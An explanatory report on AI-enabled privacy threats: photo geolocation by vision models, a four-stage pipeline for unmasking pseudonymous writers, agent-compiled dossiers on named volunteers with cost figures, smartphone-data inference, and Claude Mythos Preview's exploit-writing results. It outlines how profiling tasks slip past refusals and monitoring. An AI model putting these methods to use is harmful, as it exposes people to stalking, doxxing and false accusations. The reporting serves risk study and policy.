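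Twenty photos are too few to rank 24 models reliably, but the drop with GPT-5 is still informative. A new model can be better overall but worse at one harmful task, so a developer cannot assume that the danger rises with every release or that last year's test still applies.

Accuracy also depends on the kind of picture. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested 25 models on four sets of images. The models did poorly on generic street views but reached 61% accuracy on images like those people post on social media, probably because people tend to photograph notable places. This is a concern for privacy because a stalker is more likely to have a victim's holiday pictures than a picture of a random stretch of road.

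Scores on GeoGuessr-style tests can also overstate how precisely a model locates photographs. In *AI Geolocation Benchmark*, a website where visitors can compete against the models, a perfect guess earns 5,000 points and a guess about 150 km away still earns 4,500. Epoch AI's *GeoBench* also uses a 5,000-point scale, with scores that fall as distance increases. A model could score 90% on such a scale without ever finding the right town.

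Anthropic's figures from September 2026 are more useful here because they include the share of guesses that fell within 1 km. Anthropic used 6,000 Flickr photos from across the continents and left out pictures that nobody could place, such as extreme close-ups. The models could not use metadata, image search or any other tool. Anthropic had no human results for these photos, so it compared the models with published results from competitive GeoGuessr matches.

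| Model or group of players | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 16.7% |
| GeoGuessr Champion Division (top 0.01% of players) | 151 km | not given |
| GeoGuessr Master Division | 174 km | not given |
| GeoGuessr Gold Division | 1,714 km | not given |

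Anthropic concluded that the best models are approaching superhuman ability at locating outdoor photos. It attributed the Mythos models' jump over Opus 5 to better vision and more knowledge of the world, both general improvements. The models may have seen some of the older photos in training, but results were similar on a separate set of newer photos.

The comparison with people is rough. The players saw Street View scenes, which were much harder for models than social media pictures in the 2025 benchmark, so the models may have had the easier task. But the players could look around and move through the scene, while the models had a single image.

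For misuse, the share of guesses within 1 km (the last column) probably matters more than the median error. Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 have almost the same median error, but Kimi K3 gets within 1 km about 1.7 times as often, and anyone can download it. Even the best model gets within 1 km on only 23.7% of photos, but a stalker may have a whole social media feed to work with. If each photo gave an independent 23.7% chance, ten photos would give about a 93% chance of at least one guess within 1 km. The chance would be lower if the photos came from the same hard-to-place area. The stalker would also have to work out which guess was right, but a search engine could help with that.

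### The same job, done quicker

Many people were unimpressed. Eliot Higgins, the founder of Bellingcat, agreed that the models had improved dramatically since 2023. But in a comment that Willison reposted, he compared them to an electric whisk replacing a hand whisk, "just the same job done quicker". You still have to check the result. Several readers of Slashdot said that people had been doxxing each other from photos long before ChatGPT, and one argued that anybody who posts a picture has given up their privacy in it.

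They were right that the ability was not new. Slides from a Georgia Tech lecture trace a series of specialised programs for the task, from IM2GPS to PIGEON, which appeared in 2024, followed by the question "Why don't we just ask ChatGPT?" Some of what looked superhuman in April 2025 was also expertise that most people had never encountered. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, compared watching o3 play to being a chimpanzee looking at a helicopter. But when Piper asked how anyone could recognise her beach, surfing hobbyists told her that the waves, slope and sand held far more information than she had thought.

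But very few of the people who might want to find someone have a surfer's eye or a champion's patience. One Slashdot reader argued that scale matters, since there is nothing wrong with seeing a stranger at the beach, but following them home and photographing them constantly is different. Anthropic makes a similar argument about intelligence work, where it says people are protected by "not secrecy so much as cost".

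Both sides can be right, because a novice gains more from a model than an expert does. Bellingcat's investigators were already skilled and had Google Lens, so in mid-2025 the best chatbot gave them only slightly better answers. Bellingcat's tests measured accuracy, not effort saved, so they show little about what a jealous former partner with no training would gain. It is also hard for victims to protect themselves. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* warns that most people don't know that ordinary AI tools can locate their photos even with the GPS data removed.

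## How do language models unmask pseudonymous writers?

Deanonymization means linking a pseudonymous account to a real person, or to another account of the same person. Someone who posts under an invented name may mention a job, a home town, an unusual hobby and a conference they went to. Each detail fits thousands of people, but the combination may fit only one. A language model can deanonymize the account by picking these details out of the posts, looking for people who share them, and checking the most likely candidates.

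A patient investigator could always unmask pseudonymous writers. Most of these writers have relied on practical obscurity, the privacy that comes from facts about them being scattered and hard to collect.

### The Netflix Prize attack

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered a million dollars for a better way to recommend films. To help contestants, it published about 100 million ratings from 480,189 subscribers, without their names. Each record listed films, with a score from one to five and a date for each. Netflix assured customers that even if they knew all their own ratings, they probably couldn't reliably find their own records.

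In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) showed that a stranger could find someone's record in an anonymized set of film ratings using only a little information. The attacker knows roughly how the person rated a few films, and roughly when. A program compares this information with every record and gives points for each film where the rating and date roughly agree, with more points for films that few people have rated. It reports a match only if the best record is well ahead of the runner-up.

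Eight film ratings were enough to single out 99% of subscribers' records, even if two of the ratings were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings with more accurate dates were enough for 68%. The method works because people's tastes differ so much that most subscribers' ratings didn't closely resemble anyone else's in the data. An attacker could probably learn enough about someone's ratings from a chat about films at work.

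Narayanan and Shmatikov then looked for a few dozen users of IMDb, a public film site, in the Netflix data. They found two very strong matches but could not confirm them. One of the matched users had privately rated films that suggested their political and religious views.

This attack needed structured data. Both datasets had to be tables of films, scores and dates, and a programmer had to decide how close two scores or dates must be to count as a match. A forum complaint about the morning commute doesn't fit in such a table, so people who wrote ordinary posts were largely safe.

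General-purpose agents can now carry out the original attack without a specially designed program. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 plain-language instructions, the ability to run code, and the records of 1,000 Netflix users. From only two slightly altered ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time and Claude 4.5 53.3%, compared with 56.0% to 60.2% for the 2008 method. With eight ratings, all three were right at least 97% of the time.

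### Guessing personal details from ordinary posts

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was an early warning about unstructured text. The researchers collected 520 profiles from Reddit, a discussion site where most people use pseudonyms. They spent about 112 hours reading the comments and recording what they could infer about each person's age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, income, place of birth and place of residence. They then gave the comments to nine language models.

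GPT-4, the best of these models, got 85.5% of the details right with its first guess and 95.2% within three guesses. It identified where people lived more accurately (86%) than their income (62.5%). In one example, a writer complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn. Staab and colleagues estimated that the model did the work about 240 times faster than people and at a hundredth of the cost.

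This test scored GPT-4 against the researchers' own conclusions, which the writers had not confirmed. The 85.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers, and if a clue misled both, GPT-4's wrong answer would have counted as correct. But the humans had the easier job, since they could use search engines and see which forum each comment came from.

The ability also seemed to grow as models became more capable in general. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 got 51% of the details right and the largest got 66%, although Staab and colleagues had not trained either for profiling. Removing names and places from the comments gave limited protection. After a commercial tool deleted every location it could detect, GPT-4 still worked out where the writer lived about 55% of the time.

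Staab and colleagues told OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google about these results before publishing them, so those four companies have known since 2023 that their models could profile people from ordinary posts. The study did not test whether a profile listing someone's age, city and job could be used to find their name.

### From a profile to a name

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they used AI. The company had removed some identifying details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) used a model to find 24 interviews that mentioned published work among the 125 with scientists. An agent with web search then looked for each publication and rated its confidence in every candidate.

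The agent was very confident about seven interviews. Li compared those transcripts with the publications by hand and accepted six of the matches. Some of the publications were dissertations, which identify the interviewee outright because they have a single author. A paper with several authors only narrows the choice. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Li reported this to Anthropic the day after the release. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

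The fullest study so far, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* by Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, followed in February 2026. It is the work by Paleka and his colleagues that CyberScoop reported on. The researchers needed test cases with known answers but did not want to unmask people who were really hiding, so they found 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each person's posts and removed names, links and usernames. An agent then searched the web for the person.

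The agent named the right person in 226 cases, named the wrong person in 25 and declined to guess in 86. Its precision, the share of its guesses that were right, was 90% (226 of 251). Its recall, the share of all targets that it correctly identified, was 67% (226 of 338). An attacker can usually raise precision by guessing only when he is sure, but this lowers recall.

Lermen and colleagues also ran the agent on three smaller groups. For the interviewed scientists, they used 33 of the transcripts Anthropic had published and judged the matches by hand.

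| Group | Right | Wrong | No guess | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 338 Hacker News users | 226 | 25 | 86 | 90% | 67% |
| 25 academics on Reddit | 13 | 5 | 7 | 72% | 52% |
| 36 Reddit users discussing their careers | 9 | 1 | 26 | 90% | 25% |
| 33 interviewed scientists | 9 | 2 | 22 | 82% | 27% |

Recall varied a lot with what people had written. Many of the career posts discussed software jobs without mentioning an employer or a project, which left the agent with little to search for.

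Each attempt to identify the person behind a profile cost $1 to $4. For the Hacker News group, that works out to roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct identification.

Agents have also helped identify people from their search histories. Ko and colleagues used records that AOL released without names in 2006. They chose 40 histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests, and left out people who had searched for their own names. An agent with web access led them to 10 people whose identities they could support with public evidence. Identifying someone this way also exposes any searches they made about illness, debt or divorce. Because the researchers picked promising cases, the one-in-four success rate does not estimate how many AOL users could be identified in general.

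### The four stages of the attack

Web agents are difficult to study, because researchers cannot separate what the model contributed from what the search engine did. Lermen and colleagues therefore also built a system that works without the web. It takes a profile and looks for the same person in a fixed collection of other profiles. They published its general design but withheld the code. It has four stages:

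1. Extract: a model reads a person's posts and writes a short summary of whatever might identify them, such as their job, city, interests and opinions.
2. Search: a program turns each summary into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Similar texts have similar numbers, so the program can quickly find the closest profiles among thousands or millions.
3. Reason: a model compares the closest candidates with the target and picks the best one or none. A more capable model can then check the choice.
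4. Calibrate: the system gives each proposed match a confidence score, and the attacker ignores matches below a threshold. For large batches, a model can instead compare pairs of proposed matches and rank them from most to least plausible.

Summarising text, searching it and comparing documents are ordinary uses of a language model, which is one reason refusals and monitoring may not catch the attack.

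In the main test, the system received 987 LinkedIn profiles and had to find each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. For comparison, the researchers adapted the Netflix method to a table of 332 professional attributes, such as cities, companies and programming languages. The table below gives each method's recall at different levels of precision.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 98% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
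|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| With the reasoning stage | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

Recall of 45.1% means the system correctly matched about 445 of the 987 people. At 99% precision, it made only four or five wrong matches and offered no match for the other 537 or so. An attacker who accepts 90% precision finds about 90 more people but makes about 55 more mistakes. A scammer who sends thousands of emails might accept the extra mistakes, but the people wrongly identified might be blamed for something a stranger wrote.

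The reasoning stage made the largest difference at high precision, where it raised recall from 4.4% to 45.1%. Search produces good shortlists but often ranks the wrong account first. In a separate test on Reddit, the right account was among the top 15 more than 80% of the time but came first only about 60% of the time. The similarity scores also did not reliably show which matches were correct. A model that weighs the evidence for each candidate helps with both problems, so better general reasoning makes this attack more effective. In the LinkedIn test, more reasoning effort raised recall from 36.0% to 45.1% at 99% precision, though it made no real difference at 90%.

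The jump from 0.1% to 45.1% probably exaggerates the advantage over older methods, since the Netflix attack was not designed for career histories. Lermen and colleagues also ran a test closer to the attack's original purpose. They took 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films in several communities and tried to match each person's posts in the largest community with their posts in the others. At 99% precision, the older method matched nobody and the new one matched 2.8% of users. At 90% precision, recall rose from 3.1% for people who had mentioned only one film in both places to 48.1% for people who had mentioned ten or more.

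### Larger crowds and missing matches

A real attacker may have to search millions of accounts, and the target may not be among them. Lermen and colleagues studied both problems by splitting the comment histories of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later part, separated by a year. They placed the later parts among 10,000 profiles and asked the system to match them to the earlier parts. It found 67.3% of the matches at 90% precision and 38.4% at 99% precision.

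Recall fell by a similar amount each time the researchers made the candidate pool ten times larger. If that continued, recall at 90% precision would still be about 35% with a million candidates. Lermen and colleagues call this a coarse extrapolation, and it rests on only three pool sizes, the largest being 10,000. The LinkedIn test is somewhat stronger evidence because it used a larger pool. In that test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000.

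Missing matches are a more serious problem for the attacker. In the main tests every target had a match somewhere in the pool, so the system could go wrong only by picking the wrong person or giving up. If many targets have no match, the system also has chances to name someone when the right answer is nobody. In slightly simplified notation, Lermen and colleagues' formula for precision is:

precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

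Here π is the share of targets who have a match in the pool. T is the share of those targets the system identifies correctly, and W is the share it matches to the wrong account. F is the share of targets without a match for whom the system names somebody.

Suppose that T is 40%, W is 2% and F is 1% (invented figures), and that the attacker tries 10,000 targets. The rows below all use the same system and differ only in how many targets have a match.

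| Targets with a match | Right guesses | Wrong guesses | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 200 | 95% |
| 5,000 | 2,000 | 150 | 93% |
| 100 | 40 | 101 | 28% |
| 10 | 4 | 100 | 4% |

When few targets have a match, an attacker can limit false identifications by raising the confidence threshold. Lermen and colleagues report that, with a strict enough threshold, their system kept about 9% recall at 90% precision even if only one target in 10,000 had a match.

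That is probably more than their test can support. According to the formula, the system could reach 90% precision in this situation only if F were below about one in a million, and the researchers had only about 5,000 targets without a match. The result must therefore come from a threshold so strict that the system named nobody for any of them. If F were actually one in 5,000, the system would still make no false matches in this test about 37% of the time by chance, and the real precision would be about 4%. The finding suggests that a cautious attacker can avoid most false matches, but it doesn't show that he could trust his results when matches are that rare.

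### Would it work on people who are really hiding?

Most of the test subjects had not tried to hide their identities. The Hacker News users had published links to their own LinkedIn pages. Even with the links removed, their profiles could still mention universities, colleagues and local cafés, because they had not been writing cautiously. A reader raised this objection to *Large scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, the researchers' summary on the forum LessWrong, and the full study acknowledges that these profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts.

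Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may be too high for this reason. But they argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be similar in real attacks, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to make more mistakes about ordinary accounts. Even if they are right, precision would fall. The Hacker News test produced 226 right guesses and 25 wrong ones, a precision of 90%. If more careful writers had reduced the right guesses to 50 and the wrong ones had stayed at 25, precision would have been 67%.

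The interviewed scientists are a more realistic test because Anthropic had tried to conceal their identities, but nobody outside the company can check the answers. Lermen and colleagues rejected two of their agent's 11 identifications because details in the transcripts contradicted them, and they say the remaining nine, like Li's six, cannot be fully verified. The nine are about 7% of the 125 scientists. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) later examined all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches that passed several rounds of checking, or 3.4%. The true number could be higher, because an agent may miss people or identify them without leaving enough evidence for a researcher to confirm the match.

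It is also unclear whether the models work out identities or remember them from training. Lermen and colleagues think memory cannot explain everything, because the results improved when the models reasoned more. They also suspect that the training data includes Hacker News and Reddit but not LinkedIn profiles.

Wen and Li tested this more directly with 822 people who had introduced themselves by name on a Reddit question-and-answer forum. They had a model write an imaginary interview with each person, using facts from the person's public web pages but leaving out the name. The best models identified 47% to 48% of the people with web search. Three open-weight models identified 15% to 28% without search, so memory plays a part.

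In tests of one of these models, Kimi K3, Wen and Li separated the interviews where the model searched for the right name before seeing it in any result from those where the name first appeared in the results. With search switched off, Kimi K3 still identified the person in 81% of the first group but only 25% of the second. It seems to have remembered many of the people in the first group and needed the web for most of those in the second. The people in this test had a public presence online, so a model is more likely to remember them than someone who has only written under a pseudonym. For an obscure person, how often the model finds the name by searching is probably a better guide to the danger.

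### The same clues at a lower price

According to Lermen and colleagues, the models use clues that a skilled investigator would also recognise, and the important change is that unmasking someone takes less effort. They estimate that an agent needs minutes where an investigator would need hours, but they did not report timing any investigators on the same profiles. Staab and colleagues' comparison of models with human readers supports the same conclusion, but it covered only the guessing of personal details.

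The distinction between cost and skill matters less when there are many accounts to search. A person could compare two profiles as well as a model can, but no one would read 89,000 profiles to find one former colleague.

The attacker still has to separate right answers from wrong ones, and models can help by rating their confidence in each guess. In six of the setups Wen and Li tested, keeping only the guesses that the model had marked as highly confident raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. Other models' confidence ratings were less reliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right only 44% of the time when it rated its confidence "high", so an attacker would need to test his model on known cases first.

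As unmasking becomes cheaper, writers cannot easily protect themselves by being more careful, because other people may already have copies of their old posts. Li points out that anonymous interviews with scientists can also become easier to identify after release, as the scientists publish the work they described and as models improve.

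## What can an AI agent find out about a named person, and at what cost?

For about $100, an AI agent can write a long and mostly accurate profile of someone from publicly available sources. The main evidence is *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen et al., 2026), which reports tests of such an agent on volunteers. The agent starts with a name and looks for everything else about the person, including relatives, love affairs and a home address, whereas earlier work by Lermen and colleagues started with a pseudonymous writer's online account and looked for the name.

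The agent needs only a name and enough extra information to rule out other people who share it, according to Antipov (2026) in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, published on the Russian site SecurityLab. The agent searches social networks, public registers, websites, photographs and commercial databases, and checks its guesses against other sources. The researchers gave it no access to closed government or company systems. But the commercial databases included services that search data from past leaks, so some of this information was publicly available only because somebody had leaked or stolen it.

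### Privacy that depends on effort

Practical obscurity protects people whose lives are already partly public. One website may name a woman's employer, another describe her sister's wedding, and a third show her front door. A stranger could always have found all three, but hardly anyone would have spent days looking, because the average person, as Paleka and colleagues put it, "was never worth the effort of an investigation".

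Courts have treated this difficulty as a form of privacy. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice made Google remove from its search results a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debt. According to Paleka and colleagues, the court reasoned that a search engine can interfere with someone's privacy by bringing facts together, even if every source is public.

US law recognises the same idea under the name practical obscurity. US courts have also used the mosaic theory, which holds that many harmless observations can add up to an invasion of privacy. Anyone in the street can see where a man goes this afternoon, but courts have treated long-term tracking of a person's movements as a search under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits government searches. These rulings concern search engines and the police, so they probably offer little direct help to someone being investigated by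 a neighbour's AI agent.

Practical obscurity was never complete. Data brokers already compile detailed profiles of consumers, face-search services index photographs from across the web, and skilled investigators can identify people from scattered clues. These methods required specialised data and tools or a lot of human work, which limited who could use them and on whom.

### The agent against three private investigators

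To measure how much of that work an agent can replace, Paleka and colleagues hired three experienced private investigators. According to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the investigators and the agent answered the same 88 questions about seven volunteers, on topics such as family ties, romantic relationships and where the person lived. The investigators could use AI as well as their usual professional tools.

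After about four hours, the investigators had answered 55% of the questions correctly, at an average cost of $284 per investigation. The agent reached the same score for $16. With an average of $70 to spend, it answered 78% correctly.

With between 12 and 13 questions per volunteer, each right answer cost about $41 from the investigators and about $2.30 from the agent at the same score. Raising the agent's score from 55% to 78% cost about $19 for each additional right answer, still less than half the investigators' rate.

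Antipov reports that the agent answered 15 questions that none of the three investigators could. The agent answered about 69 of the 88 questions (78%), so at least one investigator could probably answer most of those too. The agent therefore did somewhat better work than the professionals, but differed from them much more in price than in skill.

The test put the investigators at a disadvantage because they could not interview witnesses, visit places or use offline sources, all of which they might do and charge for in a normal case. The group of seven volunteers was also very small, so one person with an unusually large online presence would account for about a seventh of the questions. The researchers built this agent for the task and withheld its details to prevent misuse. Someone who types a name into an ordinary chatbot may get worse results.

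### What 10,000 dossiers would cost

In the larger part of the study, the agent wrote dossiers on about 140 volunteers. The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100. Eighty-nine people read theirs in full and answered questions about it. They rated the dossiers' accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average, and their median estimate of the time a person would need to do the same work was 30 hours. Antipov adds that 12% doubted a specialist could do it at all.

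The investigators charged an average of $72 an hour, so 30 hours would cost $2,160. The table below shows what each method would cost for 10,000 people if prices stayed the same.

| Work | Cost per person | Cost for 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator answers 55% of the questions | $284 | $2.84 million |
| Agent answers 55% of the questions | $16 | $160,000 |
| Agent answers 78% of the questions | $70 | $700,000 |
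| Investigator writes a full dossier (30 hours) | $2,160 | $21.6 million |
| Agent writes a full dossier | about $100 | about $1 million |

The figure for human dossiers is the weakest in the table because it comes from volunteers' guesses about how long the work would take someone else. If each dossier took 10 hours, 10,000 would cost $7.2 million, about seven times the agent's price. The comparison with the investigators is better evidence because they did the work, and it gives a ratio similar to the one from the 30-hour estimate.

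Besides the expense, an operation that relied on human investigators would be hard to hide. At 30 hours each, 10,000 dossiers would take 300,000 hours, or 150 investigators working full time for a year. Anyone who hired that many people to look into private citizens would have trouble keeping it quiet. Someone with a budget and a list of names could run an agent instead, without hiring any investigators.

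A hundred dollars per dossier is still too much for some kinds of misuse. A fraudster who makes $50 from each successful deception would lose money on full dossiers, and would break even on the $16 version only if it worked on about a third of his targets. A jealous former partner needs only one dossier and may willingly pay $100 for it. A government could buy dossiers on 10,000 critics for $1 million, which is a small expense for a government. Paleka and colleagues warn that, without legal limits, AI gives governments and others unprecedented power over people's speech and privacy.

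### Facts that nobody had published

Some of the agent's findings did not appear on any single page. It worked them out by combining details that were harmless separately.

- One volunteer's current relationship seemed to go back to 2017. Other evidence showed that he or she had been with a former partner from 2017 to 2019. The agent put the two timelines together, and the volunteer confirmed that the overlap revealed "infidelity I thought was well hidden".
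- Another volunteer's family had its own email domain, kw23.ch. The agent recognised this as a short form of a street name and house number, Kirchweg 23, and so found his home. He didn't think that the address was recorded anywhere on the internet.
- A third volunteer turned out to be the child of a colonel. The volunteer had not expected anyone to make the connection, "since neither of us ever wrote this publicly".

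The volunteers may sometimes have been wrong about what was public. A relative could have mentioned the colonel in an old post, and Antipov notes that some of the surprising findings did come from things relatives and acquaintances had left online. This makes little difference to the person concerned, who can delete neither a page they don't know about nor an inference.

The agent also used technical methods that most people would not think to guard against. It guessed the names of subdomains, which are separate sections of a website with their own addresses, and this can turn up pages that the owner never linked to. It also worked out time zones from commits, the versions of code that software developers save with a program called Git. Each commit records the time and the local time zone, so a series of them can suggest where a programmer was living or travelling.

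According to Antipov, about 80% of the readers found at least one fact they considered extremely hard to discover, and the median number of surprising findings was 11. 爱范儿 reports that 27% thought the information could seriously harm them or people close to them. One dossier described how a volunteer's father had disappeared years earlier, which most of the volunteer's friends did not know.

These volunteers had agreed to the investigation and may not be typical. Some were probably programmers or academics, judging by the Git commits and one volunteer's research paper, and such people tend to leave a lot of information about themselves online. About 50 of the 140 did not finish reading and rating their dossiers, and their ratings might have differed from the others'.

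### Mistakes in almost every dossier

About 97% of the readers found at least one mistake in their dossier. When the researchers checked 20 volunteers' dossiers in detail, they found that about 3% of the statements were false, and they could not determine whether another 2% were true.

Both figures can be true because the dossiers are long. If 3% of statements are false and the errors fall at random, a dossier with 115 statements has a 97% chance of containing at least one error. A dossier of 12,800 words probably contains more than 115 statements.

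One volunteer's family had made a Facebook page for its cat, and the agent took the cat for the volunteer's sister. More seriously, the agent wrongly accused one volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, and the volunteer said that such an accusation could ruin a career. 爱范儿 reports that 13% of the false statements the study assessed could have done serious harm.

A low error rate still produces many victims when somebody makes dossiers in bulk. If a dossier contained 300 statements (an invented figure), about nine would be false. If 13% of those could do serious harm, each dossier would contain about one such statement on average, and ten thousand dossiers would contain nearly 12,000.

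The volunteers could spot the mistakes because the dossiers were about their own lives. An employer or a suspicious husband who commissions a dossier doesn't have this advantage, and the false statements appear among thousands of correct words. The more accurate the rest of the dossier is, the more likely he is to believe them. He could pay someone to check each claim, but he used the agent to avoid paying for human time.

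Errors can therefore protect some people and hurt others. A burglar with the wrong address leaves with nothing or burgles a stranger. If an employer rejects an applicant because of an invented scandal, the applicant may never find out why.

### Does it help to plant false clues?

One volunteer tried to mislead the agent by thanking an imaginary girlfriend in the acknowledgements of a research paper, changing a birth year and home town on a social network, and slightly altering the dates of an internship on LinkedIn. The researchers wanted to see whether these changes, which were small and easy to reverse, would confuse the agent or use up its budget.

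The agent checked the false details against other sources and wrote in the dossier that the volunteer was using deliberate, mild obfuscation. Only one false detail, an imaginary girlfriend, had any effect, and it made the agent spend just 5% more of its budget on checking.

The test involved one person, mild lies and plenty of true information still online, so it can't show that deception never works. Deception might work better for someone who had posted little or had planted consistent false details for years. But the test suggests that a few last-minute lies offer little protection against an agent that compares sources, and may draw attention to the person telling them.

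Deleting old accounts and tightening privacy settings should help more, since an agent cannot cross-check pages that no longer exist. But people cannot control what friends, relatives and employers post about them.

### What a phone gives away

Paleka and colleagues' agent had to search for information about people, but a phone app may already have much of it, because people routinely give apps access to their photos, contacts and calendars. Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, built an app called Priva-See to find out what an advertising company could infer from such data.

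Priva-See asked for access to photos, contacts, location, calendar events and, on iPhones, reminders. It uploaded up to 10 photos, 5,000 contacts, and 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, along with the phone's current location. It used simple rules to pick photos likely to be revealing, such as screenshots and anything in a folder with a name like "private" or "secret". Two of Meta's open-weight Llama models then drafted inferences about the owner's health, politics, relationships and habits. Finally, a model chose the five inferences that seemed most sensitive, specific and accurate. The whole process took less than three minutes on average.

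The researchers recruited 465 adults in the United States, who ran the app on their own phones and rated the inferences. They judged 48.8% accurate, 16.7% somewhat accurate, and 30.9% somewhat or extremely inaccurate.

Many of the correct inferences came from ordinary records. An ultrasound appointment in a calendar suggested a pregnancy, and the names of organisations in a contact list suggested that someone belonged to the Mormon church. People also use a contact's organisation field to remember how they met, so an entry such as "John Smith, Tinder" can reveal something about both people. The app correctly told one participant that they had ADHD, and named the medicine. Other inferences relied on stereotypes, such as a model's guess, based on a neighbourhood's voting record, that a participant was probably a Democrat.

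Nearly a quarter of the inferences were about "the user or someone close to them", and 2.2% were about a child. So a person can lose some privacy because a friend or parent installed an app.

Radway and colleagues compare these results with an earlier finding that major data brokers were right only 24.4% of the time about people's age group and gender. The comparison is loose because a broker had to guess particular facts about everyone, while Priva-See could choose whichever five inferences looked strongest for each person. Some of its inferences were also vague enough to be easy to get right, such as that a participant was a homeowner in a suburb with a moderate to high income.

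The sample was also imperfect. About half of the eligible recruits did not take part, although those who did had typical scores on a standard questionnaire about privacy concerns. About 29% of participants earned less than $25,000 a year, compared with about 8% of the US population, and few were over 65. Only the participants judged whether the inferences were accurate, and some may have preferred not to confirm embarrassing ones.

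A large company could probably do better than Priva-See. It would have more than 10 photos, months of location history and stronger models, and it would not have to finish within three minutes. Radway and colleagues therefore regard their accuracy figures as a lower bound on what a popular online service could achieve.

The participants had agreed to every kind of access that the app used. Phone owners decide whether an app may see their photos without being told what the app could infer from them. Seeing the inferences significantly changed how willing the participants were to share the data, which suggests that many had not understood what they were agreeing to. Radway and colleagues want phone systems to keep warning users about what apps could infer. Meta cannot monitor this kind of use because the Llama models are open-weight.

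### Should an AI model refuse to profile people?

In the dossier study, 42% of participants said that AI assistants should usually refuse to profile a person, 14% said they should usually help, and 44% took neither position. The participants had just read thousands of words, some painful, about themselves, so they may have been more hostile to profiling than the general public. Even so, most did not say that assistants should usually refuse. A stalker might ask for much the same research as a tenant checking a landlord or a woman checking a man before a first date.

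Paleka and colleagues want AI companies to treat intrusive investigation of ordinary people as a priority for preventing misuse, and to test for it before releasing a model, as they already do for cyberattacks. Their comparison with the investigators suggests that such a test could measure the cost of each correct answer against a professional's fee. This would be useful because a new model might find the same addresses as the last one at a tenth of the price.

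## Has the same thing happened outside privacy?

The same thing has happened in at least software security and cryptography. In 2026, general-purpose models became much better at attacking both. But developers were already testing for such attacks, so the surprise was how good the models had become, and they discovered this themselves before release.

### Claude Mythos Preview

An attacker usually needs two things to break into a computer system: a vulnerability, which is a flaw in the software, and an exploit, which uses that flaw to do something forbidden, such as running the attacker's program on someone else's machine. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that had found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser and written exploits for them.

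In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this, and that the skills "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

The change was sudden. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best model, was much better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. When researchers gave Opus 4.6 a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

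According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the test left out some of Firefox's defences, and nearly all of the model's 181 successful attempts relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. It could exploit four flaws in total, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

Some Anthropic engineers who knew little about security also asked the model to find a serious vulnerability overnight, and had a working exploit the next morning. A search of the operating system OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000, and turned up a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so an attacker would have to budget for the whole search.

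In April, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unfixed, so Anthropic could not safely describe them and outsiders could not check most of these claims. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

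AISI also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and it did so in 3 of its 10 attempts. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need to get each one right about 96% of the time to finish 30% of its attempts.

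The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems after gaining access to the network. The model failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. A month later it completed that one too, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. AISI noted that a model can improve between versions released under the same name.

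### Harder tests in May

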